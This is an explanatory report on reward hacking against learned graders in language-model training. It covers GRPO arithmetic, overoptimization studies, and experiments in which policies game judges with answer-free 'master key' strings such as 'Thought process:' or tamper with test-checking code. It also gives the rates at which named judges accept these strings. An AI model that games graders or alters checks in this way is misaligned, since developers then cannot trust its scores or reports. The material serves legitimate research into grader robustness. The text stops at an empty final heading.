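# Reward hacking of learned graders: do the exploits work whatever the correct answer is?

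## How does a learned grader train a language model, and what is reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a system's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The problem is older than language models, but a language model's score often comes from another model, called a learned grader. Developers use learned graders to score responses that no simple program could score. Because these graders make mistakes, a language model in training can raise its score either by giving better answers or by giving answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

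A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Further training turns it into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. Preference fine-tuning pushes it toward answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards it for answers that a program can confirm, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Learned graders were introduced with preference fine-tuning and have since spread to scientific, medical and other questions for which no checking program exists.

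### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. In each round, the policy receives a batch of prompts and samples one or more responses to each. The grader takes each prompt and response as input and returns a number, the reward. An optimizer then changes the policy's weights to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. This process repeats with the updated policy, often thousands of times.

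Lambert writes the core of the update as a product of two terms. The first is the direction in which to move the weights to make a given response more probable. The second is a single number for how good the response was, positive if training should encourage it and negative if not. The grader affects the update only through this number. The policy gets no correct answer to copy and no explanation of its mistakes, so nothing else in the update corrects a wrong number.

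The policy must also produce a behavior before training can reinforce it. An exploit usually starts by accident, when a few sampled responses hit a weakness in the grader. Most training recipes also penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy made before training. The penalty limits how far training can change the policy, whether or not the change is an improvement.

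### The kinds of grader

A learned grader is unnecessary when a program can check the answer, as it can for sums with an answer key or code with tests. But much of what people ask of a language model can't be checked this way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) names medicine and science as open-ended domains without such checks. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a narrower case in financial services, where an agent rewrites a user's query before searching a large document collection. Only a specialist who knows the regulations and the institution's own vocabulary can judge whether the rewrite is good. Specialists have far too little time to grade as many responses as reinforcement learning needs, so a learned grader does it in their place.

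The classic version is the reward model. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and fit it to these comparisons. The fitting relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the formula predicts the chance that an annotator prefers A:

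P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Only the difference between scores matters, so a reward model has no threshold above which an answer counts as correct. It learns whatever separated preferred from rejected responses in its data, including correctness and possibly tone, length and layout.

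An LLM judge is a language model with grading instructions in its prompt, so it needs no preference data of its own, though some developers also train models specially for grading. A reference-free judge receives the question and the response but no correct answer, and has to assess the response without one. Developers use this kind of judge where nobody has written down a correct answer, or where no single correct answer exists. Lambert reprints an influential early prompt for such a judge, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which lists helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities to consider. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the length of the responses and the order in which they appear, so its writers evidently expected both to skew the grading.

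A reference-based judge also receives the correct answer, so it only has to decide whether the response agrees with it. Programs are poor at this when the same answer is worded differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, gives the example of a string-matching checker that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In the results it collects, rule-based checkers recognized on average 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% on general-science questions. A judge that can match paraphrases can recognize many of the correct answers these checkers miss.

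A rubric judge works from a list of criteria written for one prompt. In an example from Lambert's book, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of the rubric's ten items are nearly mechanical (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), while others leave plenty of room for opinion (engaging language, no unnecessary detail). Another scheme, for science questions, gives desirable features a weight from 1 to 5 and common pitfalls a weight of −1 or −2. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the judge goes through the criteria and the training code combines the verdicts into one reward. If three criteria had weights of 5, 3 and 1, a response that met the first and last would earn 6 points out of 9.

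Rubrics break a vague question about quality into smaller ones that a judge can answer more consistently. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), they help even when a correct answer is available, because right-or-wrong marking misses much of what makes a response good. But grading with rubrics depends strongly on the judge's quality, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. *Judging the Judges* found that training with a different judge but the same rubric produced a meaningfully different policy.

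### How GRPO turns scores into learning

A raw score of 0.7 says little until something shows whether 0.7 is high or low for that prompt. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

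Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the response receives the same advantage. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage, lowers the probability of those with a negative one, and caps how much any one update can change. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. A group of eight is enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to each response it accepts and 0 to each it rejects, and that it accepts three of the eight. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

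| Response | Actually correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | No | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 to 8 | No | 0 | −0.77 each |

Training encourages Response 3, which is wrong, exactly as strongly as the two correct answers above it, and discourages Response 4, which is right, along with the failures. This happens because the calculation doesn't use the "Actually correct?" column. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives", which are wrong responses that the grader accepts.

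If the judge accepts a share p of the group, each accepted response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so the advantage is larger when acceptance is rarer. On a hard question where the judge accepts only one response of the eight, that response gets +2.65, about twice the figure in the table. This is the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, and a wrong answer receives it if it is the only one with a feature that happens to win the judge's acceptance. The advantage shrinks as more responses in the group share the feature. Once the judge accepts all eight, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group, but by then it already produces the feature habitually.

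One mistaken acceptance does little damage in a long training run, since the next update may well offset it, but mistakes that the policy can reproduce are more harmful. Across the studies they survey, Gupta and Joshi find that random grading errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger make real performance stall or collapse, sometimes even when the grader rarely erred at the start.

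### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from a proxy reward, which is what training optimizes. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. One of their examples is a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

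They also define when such a failure is possible. Write J₁(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ looks like progress and is in fact a loss. Their illustration is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy pays only for the attic, a robot that cleans the attic alone scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom still ignores the kitchen, yet it can never rank a worse outcome above a better one.

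Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. A learned grader with any systematic error will almost certainly be hackable. The definition is deliberately strict, though. A proxy counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if training would never make that change.

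When a policy trains against a learned grader, the grader's score is the proxy. Researchers estimate the true reward with a gold check, a test of correctness kept out of training, such as matching the final answer against an answer key. Many authors use "reward hacking" more loosely than Skalse and colleagues do. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any behavior that satisfies an evaluation without doing the intended task. By that definition, a policy can also be hacking if its score climbs while its accuracy stays flat.

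### The overoptimization curve

The best-known measurement of the effect comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human judgments are expensive to collect, the researchers replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the results. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

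Both ways produced the same picture. The proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The early gains depend on α and the later losses on β, so the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy and acted much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend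 on their settings.

They offer two explanations for the shape. The first is noise. A response can rank highest partly because the proxy happened to overrate it, so the real gain is smaller than the gain in proxy score. In the simple model they analyze, noise alone can shrink the real gain but never reverse it. They attribute the decline mainly to a shift in the responses, which become less and less like those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

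The curve has held up in later, larger work. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to study how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. By their analysis, the safe KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data delays overoptimization, but each tenfold increase adds only the same fixed amount to the budget.

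Both studies use a model as the gold standard, so neither measures the further gap between that model and what people want. An average score also doesn't show how a policy exploits the grader, since it could rise and fall in the same way whether the policy pads every answer or learns which particular falsehoods sound plausible.

### Fooling the grader and tampering with it

The term "reward hacking" often covers two different activities. A policy can write a response that the grader overrates, or it can interfere with the system that produces the score. The six categories in *RH-Detect* include both kinds. Style gaming and sycophancy work through the text of the response, as when a model fills a recommendation letter with superlatives because the score partly counts positive words. Reward tampering targets the scoring code, as when a model with access to the test file for a number puzzle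 replaces the checking function with one that always passes. Hard-coding the expected outputs of a known test, or changing a time limit so that a failing test passes, is also an attack on the testing setup. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a report by the evaluation organization METR in which frontier models exploited visible test cases or the evaluation infrastructure instead of completing the task.

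This report is about exploits of a grader's judgment, which here means tricks that lie wholly in the text the grader reads. *HARVE* (2026) catalogs examples aimed at reward models, several of them from legal writing: invented court cases, Latin maxims that add no substance, reasoning bent toward the outcome the user wants, and fluent but false answers. The line between exploiting judgment and tampering is not perfectly sharp. Skalse and colleagues observe that a reward function could in principle penalize tampering like any other bad behavior, if the tampering leaves a trace that the function can detect.

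The separation matters because the central question is trivial for tampering. A checking function that always passes rewards any answer, so no experiment is needed to show that the exploit works whatever the correct answer is. A grader that still reads the response may or may not be sensitive to its content, so each exploit has to be tested separately.

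## What would it mean for an exploit to work whatever the correct answer is?

Some exploits would raise the score just as well if a different answer were correct. "Truth-independent" is a convenient term for them, though the literature has no standard one. The term can mean three things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

### Three claims that can come apart

The strictest claim concerns a single response. Its score is invariant if it stays the same when only the correct answer changes.

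A weaker claim is that, across all the responses a policy produces, the grader accepts wrong responses at the same rate as correct ones. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses it accepts. The grader's discrimination is TPR − FPR. When discrimination is zero, acceptance carries no information about whether a response is right.

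The remaining claim is only about the policy. The policy's output is uniform if it has the same text, or the same style, whatever the question.

All three can hold at once. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their grader checked answers exactly, but they also made it accept any response containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code and then state an arbitrary number, in one case −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637. A response containing the word would have earned the reward whatever the correct answer was, the grader accepted both right and wrong responses that contained it, and the policy wrote code for every sum.

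A score can also correlate with correctness without depending on the correct answer. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, rewarded a policy for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", and never checked its answers, so changing the correct answer would not have changed any score. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.21%, compared with 75.85% with exact grading. Its accuracy later fell because the model kept reconsidering its work until it reached the length limit without answering.

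The climb is weak evidence that responses with these phrases were more often right. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such gains mainly to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training text. In its tests on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Egashira and colleagues measured the link between phrases and correctness more directly. Before training, they took the responses containing a given phrase and averaged the advantage that exact grading would have given them, which they call conditional advantage. For the phrase "to the result" it was +0.27, so responses that used the phrase were right more often than average. A grader that rewarded only this phrase would have an invariant score and positive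 discrimination.

Conversely, a grader can lose almost all discrimination while its score remains far from invariant. In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the correct one, and its FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of training. But an answer of 79.6, which earns the reward when the correct answer is 79.637, would lose it if the correct answer were 20.

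Discrimination can also be low when the outputs vary. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics using their own judgments as the reward, with no answer key. The judge's discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06, yet the wrong answers it accepted were tidy solutions with arithmetic errors, and no stock phrase explained why it accepted them.

We can't learn anything about the grader from uniform output. If a policy answers "C" to every multiple-choice question and the grader checks each letter against a key, the score depends entirely on the correct answer and the grader makes no mistakes.

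| Case | Is the score invariant? | Is discrimination near zero? | Is the output uniform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any response with "python" passes (Egashira and colleagues) | Yes, once the word is present | Yes, once the word is present | Yes, in style |
| Reasoning phrases earn the reward (Lv and colleagues) | Yes | Probably not at first | Partly, in style |
| Near misses pass (Egashira and colleagues) | No | Yes, late in training | No |
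| The judge has no answer key (Zhou) | Hard to test | Yes, after training | No |
| The policy always answers "C" and a key decides | No | No | Yes |

### Why invariance is hard to test without an answer key

When a judge grades responses against a reference answer, testing whether the score depends on that answer is simple in principle. The tester replaces the correct answer with a different one, keeps the question and the response the same, and compares the scores.

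A reference-free judge has no reference answer to replace, so every such judge meets the literal definition of invariance, even a perfect one. For example, a judge that computes 17 + 25, accepts 42 and rejects everything else meets it, although its score depends on whether the response is correct.

A tester also can't change the correct answer to an arithmetic question without changing the question. Suppose the tester changes 17 + 25 to 17 + 26 and resubmits the old response, "17 + 25 = 42". The response is now wrong, but it also quotes a number that no longer appears in the question, so a judge could reject it for the mismatch without doing any arithmetic. The answer to a question about the world, such as the name of a country's president, can change while the question stays the same, but a judge trained before the election will go on using the old answer.

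A judge without a reference answer can sometimes work out the correct answer itself, since a question like 17 + 25 determines its answer and a capable model can compute it. Zhou is right that such a judge is given "no access to ground truth", but the claim that it can assess only whether an answer looks correct is too strong. In Zhou's own experiments, the same model rejected almost all the misleading answers once it had to commit to its own answer first. How much a reference-free judge responds to the truth therefore has to be measured, either on matched pairs of questions or by how well it separates correct from incorrect answers over many responses.

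### What a pass rate can and can't show

Discrimination links the truth to the reward through a short formula. Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A correct response earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. One line covers both cases:

expected reward given c = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × c

Every response receives an average reward of at least FPR, and a correct response receives an extra TPR − FPR on average. This difference is the grader's discrimination. If it is zero, being correct does not increase the policy's average reward.

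Averaging over all of the policy's responses replaces c with the policy's accuracy and gives the pass rate, the share of responses that the grader accepts:

pass rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Developers watching a training run can see the pass rate on the left side of this equation but not the three quantities on the right, so a rise in the pass rate has more than one possible explanation.

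If a policy has 50% accuracy and its grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the pass rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. Suppose the pass rate rises to 72% after some training. The policy's accuracy may have improved to 70%, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. Or its accuracy may still be 50%, but its wrong answers have become more persuasive and raised the FPR to 54%, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.72.

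| | At the start | Real improvement | More persuasive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| TPR | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 30% | 30% | 54% |
| Pass rate | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Share of accepted responses that are correct | 75% | 87.5% | 62.5% |

A higher true positive rate alone couldn't explain the rise, because the pass rate would reach only 65% even if the grader accepted every correct response. In practice, accuracy and both error rates can change at the same time, and separating their effects requires a gold check.

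Zhou's experiment is close to a pure case of more persuasive errors. The judge's pass rate on the full test set rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge already accepted about 96% of correct answers at the start, so nearly all of the rise came from wrong answers, whose acceptance rate went from 0.65 to 0.91. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the policy answer without extended reasoning. This matters because, by the formula, the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is wrong 80% of the time can gain far more from persuasive errors than one that is wrong 10% of the time.

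When discrimination falls, training also pushes the policy less strongly toward right answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by (TPR − FPR)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, this gap starts at 1.22. It rises to 1.34 if the policy really improves and falls to 0.80 if its errors become more persuasive.

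### Random errors and errors the policy can trigger

Both formulas are true of any grader, because TPR and FPR are averages over the responses at hand. Assuming that the two rates are fixed properties of the grader is reasonable if errors are random, meaning that their chance depends only on whether the response is right. But if errors depend on something the policy can put into its responses, the policy can change the rates by changing what it writes. Gupta and Joshi take this distinction from Egashira and colleagues and apply it across the studies they survey. They call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

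Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors should do. If w is the share of wrong responses to a question and η is the learning rate, then

dw/dt = −η × (TPR − FPR)/σ × w²(1 − w)²

The sign of the discrimination determines the direction of learning. When discrimination is positive, wrong responses disappear, and noise only slows this. When it is zero, nothing improves systematically, and when it is negative, wrong responses become dominant. In training runs on Python programming tasks with artificial noise, the direction of learning changed at about zero discrimination, as the theory predicts.

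Several experiments confirm that policies can tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues reversed all the rewards on a randomly chosen 40% of questions, and Qwen-2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, within four points of the noiseless run. At 50% it failed to learn, which fits the theory, because a grader that is reversed half the time has zero discrimination. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why reversing the rewards for a whole group of responses does so little harm. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so if a share p of groups is reversed, the average advantage shrinks to (1 − 2p) times its clean value and keeps its sign as long as p is below 0.5. In their programming experiments, Qwen3 8B stayed within about one point of its clean score with up to 20% of groups reversed, although the confidence interval at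 20% includes a loss of nearly three points. Reversing the rewards for individual responses did more harm, with the best score dropping from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of 10%.

Noise can lower a model's final accuracy as well as slow its learning. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, start from the same expected-reward formula but keep the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward its starting point. Noise weakens the reward signal but not this pull, and they prove that accuracy therefore settles at a strictly lower level however long training lasts. With an FPR of 10% and a fifth of correct answers rejected, Qwen3-0.6B finished at 69.40% on grade-school mathematics, down from 74.33%. Across their models and noise levels, the losses ran from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi suspect that part of this loss came from the training setup, because restoring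 a standard limit on the size of each update recovered about six points in a short test.

Errors that the policy can trigger behave differently from errors that it can't. Egashira and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence of this because they compared both kinds on the same arithmetic task. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers on new questions after training.

| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
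|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers with a relative error below 1 | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A policy loses a few points when trained against a grader that initially accepts half of all errors. The "python" grader wrongly accepts very little before training, but training against it destroys the policy's ability to add. Ranking the two graders by their initial error rate or initial discrimination would have rated the more harmful one as better.

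Whether a trigger does harm depends partly on whether the policy ever produces it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the flaw weren't there. Policies also did not exploit the flaw when "python" triggered acceptance only half the time.

The other factor is whether the trigger tends to appear with better or worse answers. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B in about 60 separate runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. "Reason step by" was common before training and appeared with worse answers, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions, with 2% accuracy. "To the result" was about equally common but appeared with better answers, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" was rarer and appeared with worse answers, so the policy dropped it and reached 89%. All of these phrases earned the reward whatever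 the correct answer was, so an exploit with this property is compatible with anything from near-normal learning to total collapse.

A policy can also exploit errors that do depend on the correct answer. The near-miss grader shows this, since the policy had to come close to the right number to benefit. In a variant, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided version, yet it produced worse policies, apparently because the policies learned to overestimate or underestimate. So showing that a policy has learned to trigger false positives doesn't show whether the trick would still work if the correct answer were different.

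Some errors, such as a wrong entry in an answer key, are not random, but the policy can't influence them either. Earlier work had reported that training on an entirely wrong key reduced performance by only about 5%. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026), in a blog post about a study by Zhu and Kang, explains that many of those supposedly wrong answers were right. With a key that really was wrong, test accuracy fell by over 9%. Discrimination alone would suggest a larger drop, because a correct answer never matches an entirely wrong key, so TPR is zero and discrimination can't be positive. Lv and colleagues suggest one reason the drop is not larger is that a response with a wrong answer may still contain reasoning worth reinforcing.

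The outcome also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new questions even when almost all the correct answers had been replaced. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new questions, a sign that they had learned the specific wrong answers. Generalizing from the noise experiments is therefore risky, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. They also note that nobody has yet extended the theory of random errors to exploitable ones under GRPO.

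### Hacking as a correlation that breaks down

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that comes close to the idea of lost discrimination. Nearly every proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' strict definition. Laidlaw and colleagues start instead from the fact that people choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward for ordinary behavior. They represent ordinary behavior by a base policy, which for a language model is the model before reinforcement learning.

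A reward counts as a proxy, on their definition, only if its correlation with the true reward is positive over the base policy's behavior:

r = E[ (proxy − mean proxy)/σ_proxy × (true − mean true)/σ_true ] > 0

Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. Optimizing it produced self-driving cars that blocked the highway on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars on the ramps stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the problem didn't show up in data on their driving. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model trained against a small reward model. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, its score from a larger reward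 model fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

For a grader that only accepts or rejects, the correlation is discrimination with a scaling factor. If a is the accuracy and p the pass rate, then

r = (TPR − FPR) × √( a(1 − a) / (p(1 − p)) )

The correlation is zero exactly when discrimination is zero, as long as the policy gets some answers right and some wrong and the grader doesn't give every answer the same grade. In the worked example, r starts at 0.61. It stays there if the policy improves and falls to 0.40 if the policy's errors become more persuasive.

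But Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count the second outcome as hacking, because accuracy is still 50% and they require the true reward to fall below the base policy's level. They set the threshold there because a developer whose policy has fallen below it would have done better to keep the original model. Whether an exploit counts as hacking under this definition therefore doesn't depend on whether it works whatever the correct answer is. The "python" grader produced hacking, since accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%, but the "Certainly" grader did not, since accuracy rose to 64.3%, even though both words earned the reward under any correct answer. An exploit tied to the correct answer could also qualify. With an instruction-tuned Qwen model, Egashira and colleagues saw accuracy decline under most versions of the near-miss grader, and a decline past the starting point would be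 hacking by this definition.

Zhou's result is harder to classify. The judge approved 94% of the answers although only 20% were right, and most researchers would call that reward hacking. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the classification depends on whether the fall in accuracy from 20.9% to 20.2% is real or a chance fluctuation between runs.

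## Can a model earn reward with text that answers nothing?

It can, even when the judge has the correct answer in its prompt. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe coming across the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received each question, the 7B model's response and a reference answer, and replied YES or NO.

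During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moved sharply away from its starting point. The researchers then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. It responded to 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else. The remaining responses were mostly similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of the responses.

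*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) had already shown that constant text can beat automatic graders outside training. A fixed response unrelated to the prompt reached top-ranked win rates on popular chat benchmarks.

### How often judges accept empty text

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten strings of this kind, which they call "master keys", on a range of judges. Four are a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The others are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers submitted each string as the response to every question in five test sets, including GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (high-school competition problems) and AIME (harder competition problems). Since none of the strings contains an answer, every acceptance is a false positive. The researchers prompted the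 general-purpose judges to output NO if a solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous".

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each judge accepted the strings. The first three columns of figures are averages over the ten strings, and the last is the highest rate for any one string on any one test set.

| Judge | All five sets | GSM8K | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 83.4 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
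| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 87.6 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 21.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge (trained for grading) | 14.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 12.8 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 4.7 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier (trained for grading) | 9.7 | 9.4 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM (trained for grading) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

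A judge with a low average false positive rate can still be easy to fool with a particular string. General-Verifier rejected most of the strings almost everywhere, but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems. Larger judges weren't reliably less prone to false positives. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B models had few false positives and agreed well with human verdicts, but false positives rose again at 32B and 72B.

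These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran a similar audit on two judges released in 2026, using 471 mathematics problems and a different set of strings. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and hardly ever accepted the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected nearly every string, but accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems.

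Banning the known strings would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million sentences and words for ones similar in meaning to the English master keys. One they found, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K questions.

### Does the correct answer play any part?

A string that earns reward on thousands of questions with different answers seems to be the clearest example of an exploit that works whatever the correct answer is, although success rates vary a good deal between test sets. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" on 90.9% of GSM8K questions. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of GSM8K questions but only 15.3% of AIME questions, so something about the question or its reference answer must affect the verdict.

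Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. They occasionally saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this. To test the idea, they removed the question and gave the judge only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

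Another of their experiments fits the same idea. They had four of the judges reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B's false positive rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K but stayed at about 4% on AIME. With reasoning, Llama 3 8B accepted the strings on 78% of GSM8K questions, 43% of MATH questions and about 8% of AIME questions. Acceptance fell as the problems got harder, as it would if the judge accepted an empty response whenever its own solution matched the reference. Without reasoning, the pattern is much less clear. Llama 3 8B accepted the strings on 82% of AIME problems, which are far too hard for it to solve reliably.

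If some judges do work this way, replacing the reference answer with a false one would give a misleading result. The judge would reject the empty response because its own solution no longer matched the reference, so the score would seem to depend on what the correct answer is. It would actually depend on whether the reference is right, not on what the policy wrote. As long as the reference is right and the judge can solve the problem, "Thought process:" would earn the reward whatever the correct answer was. Zhao and colleagues varied the prompt but not the reference answer, so their experiments don't show whether judges work this way.

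### Retraining the judge

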